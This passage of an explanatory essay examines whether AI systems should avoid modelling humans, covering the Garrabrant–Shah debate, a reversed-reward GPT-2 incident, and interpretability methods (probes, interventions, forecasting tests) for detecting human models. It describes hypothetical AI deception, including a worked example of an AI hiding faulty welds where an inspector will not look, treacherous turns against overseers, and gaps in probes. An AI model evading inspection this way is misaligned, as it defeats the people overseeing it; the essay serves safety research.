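Garrabrant also saw a drawback to avoiding human guidance. Without people's examples of how to reason, training has to search a wider range of possible programs to find one that reasons well, which he thought would increase the risk of unwanted optimisers. Removing human models could therefore make agent-like subsystems less likely, by removing the need to imitate people who pursue goals. It could also make them more likely, by widening the search, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

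This risk depends on what a system contains, but representations of mental states are again the wrong thing to look for. A program can predict a player's moves by searching for the best one without storing anything about what she wants, and it can store the sentence "she wants to win" without searching for winning moves.

### Knowing about agents but not about humans

An AI that knew nothing about humans could still reason about agents, meaning anything that pursues goals. After Garrabrant and Shah's conversation, an audience member asked whether reasoning about decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, would count as modelling humans. An AI that understood agents might attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human.

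Garrabrant replied that thinking about agents in general is already frightening, but less so than thinking about humans. Shah said that developers who wanted to exclude all reasoning that could help plan a treacherous turn should probably exclude reasoning about agency too.

An inspector has time to check ten of the 100 welds on a part. An AI that represents the inspector only as an agent with limited time can put one faulty weld in a random position, and the inspector will miss it 90% of the time. Hiding two faulty welds is riskier for the AI because the chance that both escape notice is 90/100 × 89/99, or about 81%. If the AI also learns that this inspector always checks the ten welds nearest the door, it can put a single fault elsewhere and the inspector will miss it every time, so information about the person adds only ten percentage points.

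That information matters more when the inspection is more thorough. If the inspector checks 90 of the 100 welds, hiding the fault in a random weld works only 10% of the time, but an AI that knows which ten she skips can always succeed. A thorough inspection therefore protects well against an AI that understands only agents in general, but may protect poorly against one that knows the inspector's habits.

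The structural claim refers to representations of people. To cover this risk, it would have to include representations of any agent, such as "whoever is testing this design". It may be impossible for a powerful system to avoid representing agents at all. Garrabrant was very uncertain whether an AI could do anything extremely powerful without thinking about agents, and he said that many plans would fail if it couldn't. Systems that master one narrow problem, such as the shapes of proteins, may not need to think about agents, but it is harder to say whether a system that has to plan its own research would.

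One danger on Yudkowsky's list for the behaviorist genie is acting on the imagined demands of distant superintelligences, which may not exist. Limiting how well an AI predicts or influences people would not prevent this, because the AI might have no information about people at all. Arbital suggests that such agents could be easier to exclude from an AI's picture of the world than most subjects. There are no visible aliens, so leaving them out shouldn't damage the rest of that picture, unlike leaving out people.

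### Which claim covers which risk

The reversed objective that Kumar and Garrabrant worry about has occurred on a small scale. While OpenAI was training its GPT-2 language model to write text that people would rate highly, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed another term, which kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The staff were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

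The reward came from a model that predicted people's ratings, and nobody had designed it to represent their beliefs or goals. The ratings were enough for the system to learn what people least wanted to read, and a more accurate predictor would presumably have found such text more reliably. The risk therefore depends on what the objective refers to and how well the system predicts people. The related risk of threats from outsiders depends mainly on what the objective protects.

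In the table, "structure" means anything about what a system contains or computes, which is broader than mentalistic representations.

| Risk | Depends on | What developers would have to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bad designs that fit inspectors' preferences | Capacity | How closely the system can fit its outputs to inspectors' judgement |
| Steering people after many attempts or with plenty of data | Capacity | Interventional prediction and the available actions |
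| Unrehearsed deception | Capacity, and also structure if good first attempts require mentalistic representations | Interventional prediction in unfamiliar situations |
| Deception based on general reasoning about agents | Both | Representations of any agent, and the gaps that inspections leave |
| An objective with its sign reversed | Both | Objectives built from human ratings or values, and the accuracy with which the system predicts them |
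| Threats from outsiders | Structure | Objectives that give outsiders something to threaten |
| Mind crime | Structure | Computations that might amount to a person |
| Agent-like subsystems | Structure | Internal searches that could control outputs for their own goals |
| Acting on the imagined demands of distant superintelligences | Structure | Detailed models of such minds |

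## Can either claim be established for a system confined to a technical domain?

The limits in that table help only if developers can check them on a particular system. Developers might train the AI that designs reactor parts on physics and materials science, leave out novels and chat logs, and call it domain-restricted. They would still need evidence for either safety claim, because technical material can also contain information about people.

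### Traces of people in technical work

The transit problem in *Thoughts on Human Models* is an example of this leakage. Passengers will use the system, so the task is hard to specify without describing what they do. Even a very abstract puzzle contains some information about the people who designed it.

For example, a developer might train a system on multiple-choice physics problems with four options, where the writers put the correct answer third 40% of the time and in each of the other positions 20% of the time. A system that can't solve any of the problems can still learn to pick the third option. It then has about 0.08 bits of information per problem about the writers' habits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Nobody could use that to manipulate a physicist, but training that rewards correct answers also rewards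 learning about such habits.

Some technical tasks involve people much more directly. Predicting whether the car ahead will brake, for example, means predicting what its driver will do. A self-driving car has to plan around other road users, so *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines driving networks for predictions about surrounding vehicles as well as for the car's own plans.

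Records of work can also carry information about goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network trained on records of artificial agents moving around a grid towards a series of subgoals. The records did not state the subgoals, but the network learned to represent them. Probes identified the subgoals with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from roughly the middle layers onwards. An AI trained on engineers' design logs might also learn to represent what the engineers were trying to do.

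Before his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah had argued that a useful system needs a great deal of information about people. Developers want to select one behaviour from a huge space of possible ones, and each bit of information about what people want halves that space, so 20 bits shrink it by a factor of about a million. In his view, the most useful systems would be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits, and such systems would understand people very well, perhaps only implicitly. This argument is strong for an assistant that has to guess its user's unstated wishes, but weaker when engineers can write down what they want, such as the lightest part that withstands a certain pressure, because most of that information is about the part.

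### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

In the 2021 conversation, Shah suggested rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10. He claimed that a system's score depends mainly on its task and much less on where its training feedback comes from. An AI that writes advertisements has to model people whoever trains it, while an AI that predicts protein shapes does not, even if people provide the feedback. He gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, as an example of a system that does superhuman scientific work without modeling humans.

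Garrabrant replied that in some training methods, people oversee how the AI reaches its answers as well as judging the results. They were discussing iterated amplification, in which an AI learns over many rounds from human experts who have AI helpers, and debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides and a person judges. Garrabrant thought this human oversight would bring in much of "the richness of being human" even when the task was pure physics.

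Shah accepted this, saying that results can be fairly independent of humans, but that there seems to be no correct, human-independent way to give feedback on reasoning, so that feedback will contain a lot of information about the people who give it. He said he had not appreciated the point before and had started the conversation with a stronger claim.

For the reactor parts, a test rig that reports only whether a part passed gives the AI at most one bit per part, and that bit depends on the metal. If an engineer instead marks each of 40 steps in the AI's reasoning as sound or unsound, the AI receives up to 40 bits, all of which depend on her judgement. She may prefer familiar methods or skim the later steps, and training will favour reasoning that suits her. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted making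 up, but add only about 1% to a sales or marketing system. The contrast is plausible because the physics system starts with so little human information.

Developers could leave out this feedback, but then nobody would have examined how the AI reaches its results, which is the drawback Garrabrant saw in avoiding human guidance. He was unsure which risk was larger. Shah pointed out that iterated amplification can also run on results alone, though he and Garrabrant both expected its supporters to find that version much less attractive.

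### Telling physics from people

In their essay, Garrabrant and Kumar remarked that modelling is close to manipulation, which suggests that a system might slip from one into the other. Garrabrant still believed this in 2021, but he had become more concerned about whether overseers could tell the two apart by looking inside the system. This was now his main reason for avoiding human models, and the essay had left it out.

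He thought that after perhaps 20 years of hard work, researchers might be able to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that was trying to manipulate its overseers from one that was modelling them for legitimate reasons. He therefore thought developers should rule out all thinking about people, including the harmless kind, because they would have the best chance of detecting that boundary.

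For example, an AI may work out that an inspector reads the summary page first. It could use this to put the most serious warning on that page or to keep it off. Most of the computation is the same either way, so an overseer who sees only that shared part can't tell which the AI will do. Calculating the stress in a weld, by contrast, involves different subject matter. This is a good argument for inspecting a system's structure, even if mentalistic representations aren't harmful in themselves.

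Shah agreed that an AI is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He thought it could include looking at the concepts a network has learned, training it on cases meant to provoke bad behaviour, and checking what it would have done in other circumstances. If those methods work well enough, developers can let an AI form models of people and still catch manipulation.

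Shah also doubted that a very capable AI would remain ignorant of people. A science AI with goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including humans. Once running, it could learn this very quickly and then turn on its overseers. For arbitrarily intelligent systems, Shah feared the science AI more than one trained through iterated amplification, which might at least have learned to try to do what people want. Garrabrant did not want anyone to rely on science AIs forever. Neither man expected the approach to succeed, but Garrabrant wanted more research on it because no other plan satisfied him.

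### What a probe can read

Garrabrant compared the check he had in mind to a test for racial bias in a credit-scoring network. In that test, a developer sees whether a probe (a small trained classifier) can determine applicants' race from the network's last layer.

To test a network for Sally's belief about her marble, researchers could run it on 1,000 different stories and record its activations. They would train the probe on 800 stories to say where Sally thinks the marble is, and test it on the other 200. The usual formula, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives it, is

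ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations from one layer, W and b are numbers fitted during the probe's training, g turns the result into a prediction, and ŷ is that prediction.

If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the probe may have done the difficult part itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to check. The researchers probed a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, to see whether it represented its own future moves. They also trained baseline probes on the raw view of the board. If the baseline probes do equally well, the first result doesn't show that the program had computed anything itself. The same check would suit the reactor AI, because a probe may identify an inspector's likely objections as easily from the inspection manual as from the AI's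 activations.

A failed probe is harder to interpret. A network might store where the marble is and whether Sally is right about it. She thinks the marble is in the box if it is there and she is right, or if it is in the basket and she is wrong. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, which can't express this rule, so it gets at most three of the four combinations right. A probe with one extra layer can get all four. Whether the network represents Sally's belief then seems to depend on how powerful a probe is allowed. A sufficiently powerful probe could find her belief even in a printed copy of the story, because a good reader can work it out from the text.

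*Representation in large language models* (2025) treats a probe's success as good evidence that information is present, but its failure as poor evidence that the information is absent. Sometimes the probe fails to train. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports such failures and warns against reading them as evidence about the network.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found cases in which a language model could produce answers that the usual methods of reading its activations missed. Nadaf gave six models 12 simple tasks, such as naming a word's opposite or its past tense, and calculated how worked examples in a prompt changed each model's activations on average. Nadaf then added that change to the model's activations for prompts without examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, this steered the model to correct answers, but applying the model's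 own output step to its earlier layers did not reveal them. A more flexible probe found the answers in five of those cases, and nothing Nadaf tried found them in the other five.

Steering counted as successful at only 10% accuracy, and the added activations may have worked as an instruction that later layers carried out, so the answer might not have existed in any layer until then. This possibility does little to help a developer making the structural claim, because a system that can produce a representation when something prompts it to may contain nothing for a probe to find beforehand.

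How far a clean result should reassure developers depends on how often the probe would find a representation if there were one. If they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the AI represents its inspectors' beliefs, and the probe gives a false alarm 5% of the time, then:

- with a probe that detects 80% of such representations, a clean result lowers the chance to 17%
- with a probe that detects 30% of them, it lowers the chance only to 42%

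Developers could estimate the probe's detection rate by deliberately training a copy of the AI on material about inspectors and checking whether the probe detects the resulting representations. But representations that form by accident might differ from these, so the estimate could be too high.

### Changing the activations

A network may also carry information it doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe identified the correct answer in 73.9% of cases where the model had just given a wrong one. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the network's output changes.

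Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, did this with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. A linear probe at the colour word perfectly classified whether the word came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. This could suggest that the model keeps the two apart there.

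But the activations that controlled the answer at that point represented only a colour. The ones that changed answers about Anna also changed answers about the real cup almost as well. The model made the selection elsewhere, at the end of the question. When Steele and colleagues removed a small component there from OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy about Anna's belief fell from 95.6% to zero. Removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect. A developer who relied on the perfect probe would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong place.

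*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied larger models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The models read stories in which two characters each fill a container, then had to say what one character believes a container holds. In one example, the story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. The researchers also ran the model on a story that mentions tea first, where the right answer is tea. They then copied the activations at the end of that prompt into the run on the original story.

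When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the late layers of a 70-billion-parameter model, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied them from somewhat earlier layers, it became "beer", which was wrong for both stories. They had predicted this because, on their account, the earlier layers hold only a pointer to the first drink, and the later layers use it to look up the drink's name. It is hard to see how a loose association between words would produce the same result, so this is strong evidence that the model follows a systematic procedure.

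That procedure also makes it harder to prove that a system doesn't represent people's minds. The model retrieves a character's beliefs when a question calls for them. A probe applied while the reactor AI is calculating stresses might find nothing about the inspector, even if the AI could work out her beliefs as soon as a task required it.

These experiments still don't show mentalistic representations as defined earlier, because the models had to report beliefs, not predict what anyone would do. Steele and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tests. Researchers could settle the question by changing the activations for Sally's belief and checking whether the model then predicts that she will walk to the other container. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes suggestive earlier work in which changing two small models' activations along directions found by probes altered their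 performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks the probes weren't trained on. It also reports that representations of other people's beliefs can shift with irrelevant changes in wording, so a probe that works with one phrasing may miss the same belief in another.

Interventions can mislead too. Researchers who search freely enough may find activations they can replace to get the answer they want, even though the network doesn't normally rely on them. So Steele and colleagues also removed the component during ordinary runs.

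All these models had learned from human writing, which a domain-restricted system would mostly lack. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used no human writing. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict simple simulated agents that reacted to each other. Each agent had a hidden state that affected what it did next. After training on behaviour alone, the networks' activations contained an almost perfect estimate of each agent's hidden state, each in a separate part. When the researchers replaced one agent's part with the estimate from another sequence, the network's predictions changed almost exactly as they should, though this did not work for every kind of agent.

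Tracking the agents separately takes far less space than tracking every combination of their states. In one version with three agents, it takes 24 numbers instead of 728. A network that learned only from behaviour developed a separate state for each agent, which supports the convergence argument. But the agents were tiny programs with a few possible states, and such a hidden state is much simpler than a belief about the world.

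Two other results from the same work make the structural claim harder to test. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process that produces two streams of data can be described as two agents reacting to each other. This is true even of a pump and a valve, so finding agent-like components in the reactor AI would not show that it represents people. They also find that hiding one agent's actions can destroy the separation between the agents. In one case, an ideal predictor that saw both agents needed 8 numbers, while one that saw only part of their behaviour needed about 22, and the trained networks also used more. The reactor AI might see an inspector's decisions but not her conversations with colleagues. Its information about her could then be mixed with the rest, and a probe would be less likely to find it.

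### Scoring forecasts of human choices

Developers can test the capacity claim without looking inside the system. They can ask it to forecast human choices it has not seen and compare its score with that of a forecaster who doesn't have the system. A common measure is log loss, which Centaur's developers used. Here it is calculated with base-2 logarithms, so the result is in bits.

Write Y for the choice, X for the known circumstances, and M for the system, including whatever it has kept from training. The lowest average loss that anyone could achieve using X alone is H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. With the system as well, it is H(Y | X, M). The greatest possible gain is the difference between them, which is called the conditional mutual information:

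I(Y; M | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, M)

Suppose an inspector repeatedly chooses between two designs. X is her name and the type of part, which reveal nothing about her choice to someone without her records. That person's best forecast is 50% each time, for a loss of 1.0 bits per choice. The AI, whose training data included some of her earlier decisions, gives one design a 76% chance each time and is right 76% of the time, for a loss of 0.8 bits. The AI must therefore hold at least 0.2 bits of information about each choice.

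This conclusion depends on a sound baseline and enough data. If a better statistician could have reached 0.85 bits from X alone, most of the AI's gain would come from using X well. With only 100 choices, the margin of error on the 0.2 bits is about 0.14 bits in either direction.

Even with perfect data, 0.2 bits is only a lower bound on the AI's information about each choice, because the AI may have more than its forecasts use, up to the full 1.0 bits. The test can refute a claim that the AI holds less than 0.1 bits per choice, but it can't establish that the AI holds less than 0.3, which is the kind of upper bound a safety claim needs.

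*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an extreme example of a model that has information its answers don't show. The model always gives the same answer, but one of the scores it calculates for the other options determines the right answer exactly. Similarly, a reactor AI could predict "approve" every time while its score for "reject" rose whenever the inspector was going to reject a part.

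Something less extreme happens in real models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open-weight language models on games with hidden information, including a form of poker. It compared the models' answers about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, with what linear probes decoded from their activations. The probes were more accurate in four of five tests. In repeated two-player games, a player who acted on the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games. A developer who relied only on these models' stated forecasts would have underestimated what they had inferred.

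Probes could also underestimate a model's ability to respond to other agents. Sobotka and colleagues tested models in a game with two types of opponent, making the type harder to work out in each version. The larger models chose the best move most often in the hardest version, where probes were worst at reading the opponent's type. The researchers suggest that the models responded directly to the opponent's past moves and the payoffs, without first working out the type. This explanation is uncertain because the versions also differed in what the prompt contained. If it is right, the models played well without representing the opponent's type.

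Low mutual information can also coexist with high capacity. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's complete input determines its activations, so they can't contain information beyond that input. Likewise, the product of two large numbers adds no information to the numbers themselves, but a calculator that provides it is still useful. If X includes everything the AI receives, and the baseline is an ideal forecaster who already knows how likely people are to make each choice in every circumstance, then I(Y; M | X) is zero however well the AI predicts them, but real inspectors don't have that forecaster to warn them.

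Garrabrant ran into this problem in 2021, when he suggested that checking for human models might resemble checking for mutual information between the system and people. A listener objected that this standard was too easy to meet, and proposed counting only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant agreed that ordinary mutual information was the wrong measure, and he also considered it intractable. He thought the right one might be "logical mutual information", a concept nobody had yet invented. Until someone invents it, the baseline in a capacity test should be a forecaster with realistic limits, such as a standard statistical model fitted to the same records.

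### Fine-tuning and learning after release

Developers can get closer to an upper bound on a system's abilities by trying hard to bring out those it doesn't show at first. Sometimes a better prompt is enough. Without examples in the prompt, the base models that Steele and colleagues tested often failed to report the cup's real colour because they favoured whichever colour came last. Adding a few worked examples fixed this. A test without them would have missed an ability the models already had.

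Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular kind of data, is a more powerful method. The developers could fine-tune the reactor AI on records of human choices and then repeat the forecasting test. Fine-tuning Llama into Centaur lowered the model's loss by about 0.2 bits per choice. But Centaur learned from so many choices that some of that gain probably came from new knowledge rather than ability Llama already had.

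To distinguish the two, developers could fine-tune the reactor AI and an untrained network of the same design on small sets of choices. If the reactor AI reaches a loss of 0.8 bits after 100 examples and the untrained network needs 10,000, the reactor AI probably had much of what it needed before fine-tuning. It may instead just learn quickly from any data. That would be hardly safer, because an AI that needs only 100 examples to predict an inspector may get them during its normal work.

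Sometimes a single example is enough for the AI to predict someone, as with the inspector who always checks the ten welds nearest the door. Before release, the AI has no information about her and fails every forecasting test. After the first inspection, it receives a routine report listing the welds she checked. If she had chosen ten of the 100 welds at random, the chance of picking those ten would be about one in 17 trillion. The AI now has very good reason to expect the same choice next time, and its test results from before release are out of date.

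The models in the games did something similar without retraining, by inferring the opponent's strategy from a record of earlier rounds in the prompt. They became worse at this in longer games, and after about ten rounds their internal updates followed the rules of probability less than half as closely as at the start. More recent models may not have this weakness, so developers shouldn't count on it. Shah's worry about learning after release therefore applies, in a mild form, to systems far less capable than the ones he had in mind. Clearing the AI's memory between jobs and withholding inspection reports would keep the tests relevant for longer, but would also deprive the AI of information that could help it design better parts.

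Developers can put a true upper bound on the information a system holds about people if they control everything it learns from. A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that the system can't hold more of this information than it received. Garrabrant and Shah discussed training a physics AI in a simulated environment, much as Go programs learn by playing themselves. If the developers trained the reactor AI that way, and its only human input was 500 verdicts of "approve" or "reject", it would have received at most 500 bits about people from those verdicts.

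That bound holds whether or not any probe works, but it is loose. Specifying which ten of 100 welds an inspector checks takes only 44 bits, so 500 bits could describe the habits of 11 inspectors. A single page of text can contain more than 500 bits, so the bound would be far higher for an AI that had read the inspection manual. People also wrote the simulator and chose the tasks, and nobody can reliably measure how much information about themselves they put in.

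### Refuting and supporting each claim

A good test can provide strong evidence against either claim but only limited evidence for it. The claims differ in what that evidence looks like and in how a favourable result can mislead.

| | Structural claim | Capacity claim |
|---|---|---|
| What would refute it | Changing an internal state that stands for an inspector's belief changes the AI's forecast of what she will do | The AI's forecasts or its measured influence exceed the stated limit |
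| What would support it | Reading the whole program, if it is small enough, or a clean result from probes and interventions that found such states in deliberately trained copies | Serious attempts at fine-tuning that fail, and training data with little information about people |
| How it could be false despite good results | The representation has a form that the probe can't read, or appears only when the AI needs it | The tests did not bring out the ability, or the AI acquired it after release |
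| How it could be true but give little protection | A behavioural predictor does the same job | The limit is too high, or it covers forecasts but not actions that work on almost everyone |

The structural claim is easiest to establish for the small programs described earlier. Anyone can read the program with four headline counters and confirm that it contains no beliefs or goals. But the program still changes what readers click on, so confirming this does little to show that it is safe. The claim would matter more for large networks, but nobody can read one in full.

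A developer who restricts a large language model to reactor design is poorly placed to establish either claim. Work by Prakash and colleagues and by Steele and colleagues makes it likely that the original model can represent what people believe, so the developer would have to show that the restriction removed this ability rather than leaving it unused. Fine-tuning the restricted model would test this directly by showing how easily the ability returns. For a program that learned only from protein sequences and structures, both claims are believable before any testing, mainly because of what its developers left out of the data.

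Probes may be more useful for warning of a problem than for certifying that a system is safe. The reactor AI should seldom need to represent what an inspector believes, so if a reliable probe found that it did, its developers would have good reason to stop and investigate, even before knowing whether its purpose was innocent. The same finding would be routine in a sales assistant. A forecasting test can't give this warning while the AI is at work, because it measures only how well the AI predicts people when asked.
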